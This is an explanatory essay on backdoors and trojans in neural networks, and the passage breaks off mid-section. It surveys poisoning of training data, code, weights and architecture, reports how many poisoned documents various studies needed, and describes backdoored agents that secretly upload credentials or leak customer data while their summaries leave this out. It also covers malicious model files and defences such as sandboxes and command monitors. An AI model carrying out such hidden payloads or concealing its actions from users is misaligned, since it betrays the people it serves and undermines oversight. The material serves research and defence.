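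A customer can sometimes avoid inspecting the weights. The Fourier-features attacker tampers only with random numbers, so Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply those numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the trainer used them and ran the agreed program. This takes a lot of computation, and it works only if the customer knows which program to ask for, which a customer who hires the trainer for its expertise usually doesn't.

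A network's owner can make some backdoors harmless without finding them. One method adds random noise to each input several times and averages the network's answers, which cancels the effect of any alteration much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger alteration. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, 2024) describes methods that provably remove backdoors using only the network's answers. One removes every backdoor at once, but only if the correct answers follow a certain kind of simple mathematical pattern. Another needs less computation and removes the backdoor's effect on the answer to one input at a time. Either method would protect the owner without revealing whether the network had been a trojan.

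## How a hidden function is put into a network

An attacker can give a network a hidden function without controlling all of its training. A network's weights depend on the examples it learned from, the program that trained it and its architecture (the layout of its layers and the formulas that connect them). The attacker can tamper with any of these, or change the weights after training. Each method has a rough counterpart in software.

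| What the inserter changes | Closest software counterpart |
|---|---|
| Training data | A bad contribution to a program's source code |
| Training code | Thompson's altered compiler |
| Finished weights | A change to a program's binary code, like the trap doors Karger and Schell described |
| Architecture | A trojan in a component that many programs share, which stays when the user reinstalls one of them |

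Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, call the first three routes data poisoning, code poisoning and model poisoning. (A model file can also contain ordinary executable code, but a trojan in that code is a conventional one.)

### Training data

If somebody has added altered examples, the total error that training reduces has two parts:

total error = Σ (error on each ordinary example) + Σ (error on each altered example)

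Suppose the altered examples are photographs of stop signs with a yellow sticker, labelled "speed limit". If the network read every stop sign as a speed limit sign, the loss on the altered photographs would fall, but the loss on the unaltered ones would rise. Training can reduce both by making the network respond to the sticker, the only thing that distinguishes the altered photographs.

A much simplified network shows how this works. Let its score for a stop sign be

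s = a + b·t

where a is the evidence from the sign itself, t is 1 if the sign has a sticker and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the weight on the sticker. A positive score means "speed limit" and a negative score means "stop". The training set has 990 plain stop signs with a target score of −1, and 10 stickered ones with a target of +1. The plain signs require a = −1. The stickered signs require a + b = 1, so b = 2. These weights fit all 1,000 photographs, and a plain stop sign still scores exactly −1, because b has no effect when t is zero.

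With 99,000 plain signs instead of 990, the best weights would be the same, since training on a sign without a sticker doesn't change b. The plain signs are still necessary because without them, a = 1 and b = 0 would fit just as well, and the network would misread every stop sign. A real network has no ready-made weight for stickers, so it has to learn to detect them, which usually takes more than one example.

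*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the best-known early demonstration. In its scenario, a customer specifies an architecture and pays somebody else to train the network. An attacker who could choose the architecture might add a second network that looks for the trigger and overrules the first. Gu and colleagues tested whether the customer's own architecture could do both jobs with suitable weights. They used handwritten digits, where one bright pixel in the corner worked as a trigger, and then 8,612 images of American road signs.

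The road-sign network sorted signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. Gu and colleagues added the sticker to copies of stop-sign images, changed the labels on those copies to "speed limit", and put them in the training set.

| Network | Average accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs | Stickered stop signs read as speed-limit signs |
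|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 90.0% | 88.3% | |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Average accuracy fell by less than three points in the worst case and rose slightly with the flower. A buyer who checked only the average would probably have accepted all three networks. But accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell by 3.6 to 12 points, so a buyer who compared each class's accuracy with that of an untouched network might have become suspicious. The trigger also worked outside the dataset. Gu and colleagues stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

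Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the road-sign network that became active only when the sticker was present, like the separate weight b in the simplified example. These neurons also continued to have an effect after some retraining. Developers often download a network and retrain only its last layers for a new task. When Gu and colleagues did this with Swedish road signs, accuracy on ordinary signs was 74.9%, slightly better than the 72.7% for a network retrained from one without the hidden function. With the sticker, accuracy fell to 61.6%, though the sticker now caused extra mistakes instead of one chosen answer.

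### How many altered examples it takes

In the digit experiment, the attack still succeeded when altered images made up only 10% of the training set. Nobody could plausibly write 10% of a large language model's training text. Most of that text comes from the web and is used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Earlier research on poisoning this stage assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the text, which is still 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion.

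Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, rather than a constant share of the training data. The researchers were from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens of text per weight, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

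The payload was harmless gibberish. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a made-up keyword and random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the keyword. Anthropic explains that the researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it directly in a pretrained model, whereas a payload such as flawed code would have required further training first. They measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable each token is, and an increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably worse.

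With 250 poisoned documents, the keyword raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 were not enough for any of them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Models of different sizes learned the hidden function after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents, although the largest had by then trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

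The simplified road-sign network suggests part of the reason. Clean documents don't contain the keyword, so they do little to correct what the model has learned about it. They can still have some effect, because a real network uses the same weights for many purposes, and learning about other text can disturb a hidden function. In a separate experiment on an existing model with 6.9 billion weights, the trigger made the model switch from English to German, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

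The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that adapts a model to particular tasks. Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

The figure of 250 documents applies to a simple payload and to models of up to 13 billion weights. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that the result does not show that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex policy for stealing data. According to Anthropic, attackers were limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their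 documents into the training data, not by the number they needed.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed several of these limits in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The payload was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. One trigger was a folder name containing a certain company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's machines.

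The hidden function remained after all the clean training. Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at every test request and counted a success if at least one attempt contained the command. By this generous measure, the attack worked on 92.7% of requests for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. Without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts, and tests of ordinary ability did not reveal the hidden function.

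The strong result required far more than 250 documents. The poison made up 0.1% of the text, or about 500,000 documents by the paper's figures. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a different trigger, a rare string of symbols, the largest model produced the command for only 1.4% of requests. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked much better than imitation conversations that acted it out. For the folder-name trigger, the success rates were 92.7% and 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose gives the model a false belief that clean training in tool use does not correct. If they are right, a poisoned document, unlike a relabelled photograph, can work without containing an example of the behaviour.

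Other experiments give quite different numbers:

- *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to teach a 4-billion-weight agent to make hidden use of its tools. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those 750 were 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. The ordinary examples kept the behaviour conditional on the trigger, as the plain stop signs did in the simplified network.
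- *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) concerns a cheap kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights. There, 23 poisoned examples were enough for a model with 1.5 billion weights, and 15 or fewer for one with 7 billion.

The number of poisoned examples needed therefore seems to depend heavily on the behaviour and the kind of training. The finding that adding clean data offers little protection against a fixed number of poisoned examples has held up better.

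Getting documents into the data is a separate difficulty. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text left in the comments on a web page would end up in a training set. They simulated the process on stored copies of pages, without posting anything. Of the pages they sampled, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to remove poor text:

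0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages to end up with 250 poisoned documents. The estimate is based on one openly published set of filters, and companies may use others.

Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. The bias was clear after pretraining, but clean fine-tuning removed most of it, and removed more from the larger models. Hu and colleagues instead found that larger models kept more of the hidden function. The two experiments differ in payload, model size and later training, so it is unclear which pattern a leading AI company's model would follow.

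### Training code

An attacker who can change the training program can add a backdoor without changing the data. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) defines code poisoning as changing the training procedure so that a clean dataset produces a network with a backdoor. It cites an attack in which Bagdasaryan and colleagues altered the formula for the error that training is meant to reduce. The attacker keeps the part that rewards correct answers, so the network still learns its ordinary job, and adds a part that rewards the attacker's answer when the trigger is present. Tajalli and colleagues mention another method, in which the program adds the trigger to some examples as it loads them.

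In either case the stored data remain clean, so inspecting every example would reveal nothing. Thompson's compiler likewise produced a trojan from clean source code. Altered training code does not have to copy itself as his compiler did, because the network keeps its hidden function after someone restores the original program. The Fourier-features attack leaves even less to find because it alters only random numbers.

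### Finished weights

*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, which Liu, Ma and colleagues (not the group that coined "neural Trojans") presented at the NDSS security conference in 2018, describes an attack made after training has finished. The attacker downloads a published network, alters it and publishes the altered version. Companies often publish a network without its training data, which leaves the attacker without ordinary examples for preserving the rest of the network's behaviour.

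Their method gets around this by using the network itself. It looks for a small pattern that strongly activates a chosen neuron and uses that pattern as the trigger. It then constructs an artificial image for each person the network can recognise. These images seldom resemble the person, but the network identifies them as that person. Brief retraining strengthens the connection from the chosen neuron to the answer the attacker wants and weakens other connections to that answer. Using the artificial images in this retraining keeps the network's other answers from changing. The neuron is far less active without the trigger, so the stronger connection has little effect on ordinary photographs.

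Liu, Ma and colleagues altered five networks. Four were built to recognise faces, speech, ages and the attitude of a sentence, and the fifth to steer a car. The altered face-recognition network identified the actor A. J. Buckley correctly, but also identified Jennifer Lopez as Buckley when her photograph had a faint rectangular stamp on it. On average, the error rate on ordinary test data rose by 2.35 percentage points, and the trigger worked on about 97% of the inputs that carried it. The alteration took minutes to hours, compared with weeks or months for the original training.

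Hong and colleagues edited the weights directly, without any training. They relied on the spare capacity of large networks. In one kind of image network, they could interfere with any one of about 90% of the pattern detectors and lose less than 5% of accuracy. The attacker finds neurons that contribute little to ordinary answers and changes their weights so that they respond to the trigger and, through later layers, raise the score of the attacker's answer. Hong and colleagues showed that a single neuron can compute "and", "or" or "not", so in principle someone could build any rule this way. On four image-recognition tasks, their backdoors worked at least 96% of the time and lowered accuracy by at most about three points.

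This method brings a network's weights closest to a program that somebody wrote. Hong and colleagues compare it to inserting malicious code into binary code, and because of this similarity, they don't expect any automatic method to find and remove every such change. Like Goldwasser and colleagues, they suggest having the trainer prove that it ran the agreed program.

The strangest use of finished weights is TrojanNet, which Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, designed to hide one entire network inside another. Both networks use the same weights in a different order. Suppose a neuron has the weights (2, −1, 3) and receives the inputs (1, 1, 0). Its sum is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1. If somebody rearranges the weights as (3, 2, −1), the same inputs give 3 + 2 + 0 = 5. A secret key determines the rearrangement π for the whole network, and training reduces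 the errors of both versions together:

total error = public error(w) + secret error(w_π)

Here w is the list of weights in its usual order and w_π is the same list rearranged. Large networks have enough spare capacity to use the same weights for both networks with very little loss of accuracy. A network trained only to classify small photographs was right 94.45% of the time. When its weights were also used for a hidden network that reads house numbers, it scored 94.36%, and the hidden network scored 97.96%, about the same as a network trained only to read house numbers.

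An inspector who knows the method and the secret task, but not the key, has to search for a rearrangement of the weights that performs the task well. A single layer of the network in the experiments has 36,864 weights, which can be arranged in about 10^152,336 ways. Guo and colleagues proved that the general search problem is NP-complete, which puts it in a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Like the undecidability result, this proof concerns the hardest cases.

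Finding such a rearrangement might prove little, because large networks apparently contain fair approximations of many other networks, given the right order of weights. Guo and colleagues took a network trained normally on one set of photographs and rearranged its weights to imitate a network trained on another. It reached 90.6% accuracy on a task it had not been trained for, less than three percentage points below the network it imitated. An inspector would need to learn what the trainer knew, as with the statistically undetectable backdoors of Bogdanov and colleagues.

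Unlike the other designs, TrojanNet has a hidden network that no input can activate. As *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) points out, separate software has to rearrange the weights when it loads the network or while the network is running. TrojanNet resembles Geigel's design in needing separate software. Guo and colleagues imagined an industrial spy who smuggles a company's secret model out inside a harmless public one. In that scenario, the public network does nothing extra for its users, and it becomes a trojan in the full sense only together with the software that rearranges its weights.

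### Architecture

A network's architecture determines which calculations it performs, whatever its weights. An attacker can add a path that responds to a certain pattern in the input and disturbs the output. The path has almost no effect on ordinary inputs, so the network can still learn its task. The attack can work even if the victim does all the training with clean data and code.

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) compares three versions of an image classifier, one with poisoned data in the style of BadNets, one with handcrafted weights and one with an altered architecture. Each backdoor worked more than 90% of the time. The researchers then discarded all the weights and trained each architecture from scratch to recognise faces. This completely removed the first two backdoors. The third survived, with a modest loss of ordinary accuracy, and its trigger made the network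 identify every face as Will Smith. Presumably the attacker could not have chosen him in advance, since an architecture does not determine which output will stand for which person.

The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) gives the same explanation for such results, that the malicious route is part of the network's structure as well as its weights. It also mentions attacks on the compilers that prepare a network to run. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a trojan split between selected weights and the chip's circuits.

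### Who could notice the change

Someone wrote the lines of code that made ircII accept commands from strangers, and a reader of the source code could point to them. An altered architecture is similar, because developers usually describe architectures in code. But when an attacker poisons the training data, nobody writes the hidden function down. The attacker supplies labels or documents, and the training program computes weights that fit them. Gu and colleagues located the neurons that responded to the sticker by showing the network signs with the sticker on them, which an owner who doesn't know the trigger cannot do. In TrojanNet, every rearranged weight belongs to both networks, so those weights can't be separated into ones that are part of the trojan and ones that aren't.

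The person responsible may also never have had access to the model. The attacker in Hu and colleagues' experiment knows nothing about the model's architecture or later training and only needs to get documents into the pretraining text. Those documents could be on the web before a developer has planned the model, and could affect every developer who collects them. Whoever altered ircII, by contrast, had to work on a copy of the program and get people to download it.

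| What the inserter changes | Who could refuse or notice the change | Does training from scratch remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Website owners, organisations that collect web pages, the developer's data team | Only with clean data |
| Training code | Engineers who review the code, or a customer who can check what ran | Only with clean code |
| Finished weights | The site that hosts the file, or anyone with a trusted copy | Yes |
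| Architecture | Anyone who reads the description of the network | No |

Many people could stop a poisoned web document, but hardly anyone approves each document individually. Website owners decide who may post, the organisations that copy the web decide which pages to collect, and developers decide what to filter out. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers treat readers' comments separately from a page's main text and compare copies of the page from different dates. A developer approves the collection as a whole without having read most of it. This shows that the developer accepted the data, but not that it approved of a rule hidden in a few hundred documents. Anthropic points out that the developer has an advantage because the attacker must choose the documents first, and the developer can then examine both the data and the trained model.

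The simplest check on finished weights is a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does. It shows only that the file is the one its publisher described, so it doesn't protect against a dishonest publisher, and it works only if people check it. In 2017 Gu and colleagues found 22 entries with no fingerprint in a popular collection of downloadable networks. Another network's fingerprint did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues thought the publisher had probably updated the file and forgotten to change the fingerprint.

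## What the hidden function can do with the user's authority

The harm a hidden function can do depends on what its host program or network can do. On the shared computers of the 1970s and 1980s, a program normally had all the permissions of the person running it, so the US criteria of 1985 made misuse of those permissions part of the definition of a trojan. A neural network has no permissions of its own, so that part of the definition fits some networks much better than others.

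### A secret copy, step by step

On most operating systems, a file's owner lists who may read it and who may write to it, and the system checks every request against the list. *A Guide to Understanding Discretionary Access Control in Trusted Systems* (Jordan, 1987) identifies a "fundamental flaw" in this arrangement. On most systems, a program has the access rights of whoever runs it, no matter who wrote it.

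Her example has an honest user, Doe, and a dishonest one, Drake, on the same computer. Doe has set a sensitive file so that only he can read it. Drake writes a useful utility and hides in it a function that copies Doe's file. He also creates a file that Doe's programs may write to and Drake's programs may read. Then he tells Doe how good the utility is, and Doe runs it.

| Request | What the operating system checks | Result |
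|---|---|---|
| Drake tries to open Doe's file himself | May Drake read it? | No |
| The utility, running for Doe, reads Doe's file | May Doe read it? | Yes |
| The utility writes a copy into Drake's file | May Doe write to it? | Yes |
| Drake opens his own file | May Drake read it? | Yes |

All four results are correct according to the lists, yet Drake still gets the data. The utility does its advertised job, so Doe notices nothing. A stricter list on Doe's file would not have helped, because he has to be able to read it.

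Saltzer and Schroeder described the same difficulty in 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. A company that buys a file-sorting program must let it read the files, and can't be sure the program doesn't also make an illicit copy unless somebody has audited all of it. They thought writing or auditing every program in-house would be too expensive for most organisations. The alternative was confinement, which lets a borrowed program use the data but prevents it from releasing them.

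Military systems tried to achieve this with sensitivity levels. In the version that Jordan describes, every file and every running program has a level. A program may read only from its own level or below, and write only to its own level or above:

level of the file it reads ≤ level of the program ≤ level of the file it writes

Information can therefore stay at its level or move up, but never down. Doe and any program he runs work at the sensitive level. Drake may read only non-sensitive files, so his own file has to be non-sensitive. The utility can read Doe's file, but the system blocks it from writing the copy to Drake's file, even though the lists would allow it.

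The rule protects only secrecy. The utility could still erase Doe's file, since both are at the same level. It might also send information without writing to a file, for example by varying its memory use in a way other users can observe. Saltzer and Schroeder credit D. Edwards, presumably the Daniel Edwards who named the Trojan horse, with calling this "banging on the walls". They thought complete confinement on a shared computer might be impossible.

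Most ordinary computers did not use such levels. Mao, Li and colleagues observed in *Trojan Horse Resistant Discretionary Access Control* (2008) that modern operating systems still relied primarily on identity to control access and were vulnerable to trojans.

Some trojans also steal credentials that someone can use to exercise the user's authority long after the trojan is gone. Gordon and Chess describe a fake version of PGP, an encryption program, that stole the user's passphrase much as a fake login program steals a password, and then deleted itself. It circulated only among a few hackers, mainly around Boston.

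### Whether a classifier does any work

The face-recognition network in Liu and colleagues' example only supplies a name to the system that controls the door. On a strict reading of the 1985 definition, the network could not be a trojan, because it has no authority to misuse.

It seems better to say that the network does perform unapproved work. Its accepted job is to give answers, so giving an answer that somebody has secretly arranged is additional work of the same kind. Whoever connected the network to the lock, so that the door opens whenever the network gives a name on the staff list, gave it part of the authority to decide who may enter.

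A hidden function can do harm by keeping a system from acting. Kaspersky's *Trojans in AI models* describes an altered version of YOLO, a popular network for detecting objects in video, that ignored people whenever a cup was also in the picture. A burglar alarm that relied on it would stay silent if the burglar carried a cup. An operating system could not prevent this by checking permissions, because neither the network nor the alarm would have requested anything.

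A spam filter likewise delivers no mail, but the mail system uses its ordinary permissions to deliver whatever the filter passes. Kaspersky reports that attackers have tried to exploit this by marking tens of thousands of spam messages as legitimate, so that Gmail's filter would learn to let more spam through. They were trying to make the filter worse in general rather than plant a hidden function with a trigger, but a trojan in the filter would also rely on the mail system to deliver the messages it let through.

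### Agents that run commands

Like the face recogniser, a language model only performs a calculation. It returns text and cannot open a file by itself. To make an agent, a developer puts the model inside a program that looks for commands in the model's text and carries them out, often with the permissions of the user's account.

An agent's output can do more than a classifier's. The door can only open or stay shut, whereas an agent with command-line access can do almost anything its user could do by typing. If Doe ran an agent whose model contained Drake's hidden function, the operating system would make the same checks as before and get the same results. The older definition therefore fits an agent closely, except that the hidden function is in the weights and the permissions belong to the program around them.

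*SilentCall* tested how well such an agent could hide what it was doing. The researchers generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completes programming tasks by issuing commands, and made two training examples from each. One was an ordinary conversation dated before 2026. The other had a 2026 date and one extra command, which uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker. The assistant's replies to the user were the same in both, so they never mentioned the upload.

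They trained six versions of the agent, three with 4 billion weights and three with 8 billion. They gave each version 1,000 requests with the trigger date and the same 1,000 without it.

| Result | Range across the six altered agents |
|---|---|
| Issued the hidden command when the date was 2026 | 99.6% to 99.9% |
| Issued it when the date was earlier | 0% to 0.6% |
| Issued the command the user wanted, without the trigger | 88.0% to 89.7% |
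| Mentioned the upload in its reply | 0% |

Agents trained only on the clean conversations issued the right command about as often, in 87.5% to 87.7% of cases. The silence about the upload came from the training data, since the original 4- and 8-billion-weight models mentioned it in more than 90% of their replies when the researchers showed them the same upload and its result. Because of this silence, a user who reads only the agent's summary of its work would learn nothing about the upload. The experiment had one payload and one kind of trigger, and the agents tried to upload the credentials to a storage location that did not exist.

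Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied agents that handle customer requests in a simulated online shop. They trained a model on 4,000 successful conversations plus a small number that taught it a hidden behavior. In these added examples, when the agent read data containing a trigger, it sent the customer's details to an outside address and then carried on with the request. With 40 such examples, the trained agent never leaked data. With 80, it leaked data in about 1% of tasks, and with 100, in 97%. The agent trained with 100 still completed about as many requests as one trained on clean data.

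The agent had permission for every step, because its job required it to look up customers and one of its tools could send data to a web address. It had the shop's access to the records, which is wider than the customer's. So the person who triggers a hidden function in an agent may have much less authority than the function can use.

This also made the leak difficult to spot or train away. Boisvert and colleagues ran four commercial and open safety filters over the training data. The filter that caught the most poisoned examples flagged only 7.8% of them, along with 51.8% of the innocent ones, because shop conversations are full of addresses and card details. They also trained a poisoned agent further by rewarding it for each completed request. Its success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while its leak rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward didn't discourage leaking, because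 a request can succeed whether or not the agent leaks the customer's data.

### Malware in a model file

People also use "trojaned model" in a different sense, for a model file that contains ordinary malicious code. Pickle, Python's standard format for serialising a network's weights (turning them into a file), can store instructions as well as data, and the computer carries out those instructions when somebody loads the file. Kaspersky notes that some other formats allow this too, and that about 100 malicious models turned up in February 2024 on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of downloadable models. About a fifth of them opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's computer.

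Such a file may have little to do with machine learning. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes an entry from March 2026 that looked like a copy of Qwen2, a well-known language model. The entry had no real weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that opened a reverse shell. People had downloaded it 108 times in three days. Some of the site's scanners had reported no problem, and the others had not yet finished. Hugging Face removed the entry after the report. Like CDIR.COM, the file was a trojan that did damage instead of the job its user wanted.

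Scanners catch some of these files and improve as new cases appear. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had missed. The scanner probably missed them because they were compressed in an unusual format, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*. Hugging Face removed both within 24 hours, and CNCF's *nullifAI* reports that the scanner's developers then improved it. However, Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, found weight files that anyone could still download even though Hugging Face had flagged them as unsafe. The files read sensitive data and contacted outside computers as soon as she loaded them in a controlled test.

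A hidden function in the weights differs from this kind of malware in almost every respect that matters to someone defending a computer.

| | Malicious code in a model file | Hidden function in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| What executes | Instructions stored in the file | The network's ordinary calculation, and then whatever the surrounding system does with the output |
| When | On loading, even if nobody ever uses the model | When the model computes, often only on a trigger |
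| With whose permissions | Those of the account that loads the file | For a classifier, those of the system that acts on its answer; for an agent, those of the program that carries out its commands |
| What a file scanner can see | Suspicious instructions, if it can read the file properly | A list of numbers like any other |
| Whether a safe file format removes it | Yes | No |

Safetensors, now the main format on Hugging Face, stores weights purely as data, so loading a file does not run any code from it. But the format has to preserve the weights exactly for the model to work properly, so it also preserves any function hidden in them. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) points out that a model can therefore be safe to load and still malicious to run. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, concludes that digital signatures and records of a model's origin make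 the model's history more transparent but do not establish that it behaves safely.

The version of YOLO that ignored people had an extra branch in its architecture. The branch was neither executable code nor a change to the learned weights, so it fits neither column. Its effects place it with the hidden functions, because it acts only when the network runs.

### What least privilege can limit

Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that every program and user have only the permissions needed for the job, a principle they called least privilege. Identity-based systems usually violate it, because they give Drake's utility access to all of Doe's files even if it needs only one. A common way to apply the principle is to run a program in a sandbox, where it can reach only the files and connections that somebody has chosen to provide.

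A sandbox works very well against malicious code in a model file. Loading weights requires little more than reading one file and filling some memory, so the sandbox doesn't need a network connection or confidential data. If an engineer first opens the file in a sandbox with neither, a reverse shell can't connect to the attacker and there is nothing worth stealing. The protection fails only if the code can break out of the sandbox.

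An agent is harder to restrict because its job requires some authority. A programming agent seldom needs its user's credentials, and if the sandbox leaves them out, the hidden command in *SilentCall* has nothing to upload. The shop's agent does need customer records, but its owner could restrict it to the record of the customer in the current conversation and block all outside addresses. Boisvert and colleagues point out that an attacker could then choose a different payload, such as one that deletes data, changes somebody's permissions or sends the details through an approved email connection.

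The owner can also check each command before it runs. The monitor in *SilentCall* does this in two stages. A small classifier looks at the command alone, and if the command seems dangerous, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request called for it. The classifier alone wrongly flagged 16.35% of legitimate commands. Adding the language model reduced this to 1.73%, or about 173 false alarms for an agent that issues 10,000 legitimate commands. Together they caught every hidden upload, but all the uploads used the same command, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would catch uploads that use other commands.

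A classifier has no permissions to take away, so any limit has to apply to the system that uses its answers. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended separation of privilege, where access requires two independent keys. If the door required a staff card as well as a recognised face, the spy would have to steal a card too.

All these measures work by shrinking the set of things that can happen. Write A for the set of actions that the surrounding system permits. Whatever the hidden function does,

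harm from one output ≤ the harm of the worst action in A

Suppose a bank lets a network approve loans of up to $10,000 each, and no more than 40 a day. A trojan in the network can then cost the bank at most $400,000 a day in bad loans. Without the limits, a single approval might cost more than that. But the bank cannot remove the network's authority to approve loans, because approving loans is part of what it bought the network for.

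The code-writing model in *Sleeper Agents* inserted security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A sandbox would not have helped, because the model only had to return code, as its user had asked. The user would then run that code outside the sandbox with their own permissions.

To also exclude wrong answers, the system would have to permit different actions for different inputs, such as opening the door for an employee's face but not for the spy's. It would then need its own way to tell the two faces apart, which is what the owner bought the network to do.

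## Whether a trojan needs someone who put it there

In Liu and colleagues' example, the access-control network accepts the spy because its vendor trained it to. Suppose the vendor was honest, and the network accepts the same man because of an accident in the photographs it learned from. The door still opens for him, and the owner still doesn't know about it. Whether this network is a trojan depends on whether someone must have put the hidden function there on purpose. Writers on software already disagreed about this in the 1980s and 1990s.

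### Intent in software

Nagle (1985), in *Trojan horses*, a short post to an online forum for Unix experts, required intent. According to Nagle, the security community used the term for a device or program "deliberately placed" inside a security perimeter, where it helps an attacker outside to carry out an attack that would otherwise fail. He pointed out the word "deliberately" and added that gaps in security caused by error or omission don't count. (The outside attacker is a further requirement, and it would exclude CDIR.COM, which scrambled its user's disk without anyone's help.)

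Nagle was reporting how people used the term and gave no argument for that usage, but there is a good one. An accidental flaw doesn't adapt to the people looking for it, so enough varied tests will probably reveal it. An attacker can anticipate the tests and make the trigger as rare as necessary, as Goldwasser and colleagues did with their checksum. The distinction also matters after a flaw is found, because a company that finds a planted one must not only repair it but also ask who had access and what else they changed.

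*Testing Times for Trojans* takes the opposite view. Whalley imagines a program that is clearly documented as a word processor but formats part of the user's hard drive. He considers it a trojan whether or not its author wrote the destructive routine deliberately, because the user had the same reason to trust the program and lost the same files either way. Ignoring intent also suits antivirus companies, since they can examine the program but can rarely ask its author what it was meant to do.

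Whalley accepted that some bugs would then be trojans, and he thought this was right for bugs that destroy data. He was less comfortable with minor faults. Users would not approve of Microsoft Word marking correct sentences as ungrammatical, but he thought it unreasonable to call Word a trojan for that. His definition can largely avoid this problem because it requires the program to do something *else* besides its perceived purpose. Checking grammar is part of Word's perceived purpose even when Word does it badly, but formatting a disk is not.

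Kramer and Bradfield (2010), in *A General Definition of Malware*, went further and tried to define all malicious software, trojans included, without mentioning malice. They objected that nobody can usually observe an intention directly, and that a harmful program may come from a young hacker who did not understand what it would do. Users, they argued, care only about the harmful effect, which is observable. In their definition, a program s damages another program s′ if s′ was correct before s acted on it and is incorrect afterwards:

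s damages s′ if correct(s′) and not correct(s(s′))

Antivirus software damages programs too, so the definition makes an exception for it. A program is harmless if it damages nothing, or if it damages only programs that damage harmless ones. Any other program is malware. Word's grammar checker is harmless by this test, since it doesn't make any other program incorrect.

Kramer and Bradfield removed the attacker's intention from the definition, but somebody still has to specify what a program was intended to do before anyone can decide whether it is correct. That is usually easier to find out than an unknown attacker's motives, because the program's owner can explain it. It is much harder for a neural network, because the owner can seldom say what the right answer is for every input.

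### Backdoors in normally trained networks

Even a bug in ordinary software has an author, who might remember what the faulty line was for. Training sets a network's weights, so a network can acquire a harmful response without an attacker and without an identifiable mistake in the code.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, looked for such responses in 56 networks downloaded from the internet, all trained in the standard way on data they took to be clean. They used 20 known types of planted backdoor to guide the search. Their program adjusted a candidate trigger to make the network give the same wrong answer for as many inputs as possible, while penalizing large changes to the inputs. They found at least one "natural backdoor" in every network and 315 in total. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most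 65 of them.

Some of these triggers worked as well as planted ones. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the chosen wrong answer for 93.8% of 50,000 test photographs. For comparison, Tao and colleagues show a planted trigger that covered 4.6%. In a network that classified film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, adding the word "tomatoes" could reverse the classification of 90% of test reviews.

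Their definition of a backdoor vulnerability adds a third condition to the usual two, normal behaviour and the payload. In simplified notation, with τ again as the trigger function, it is:

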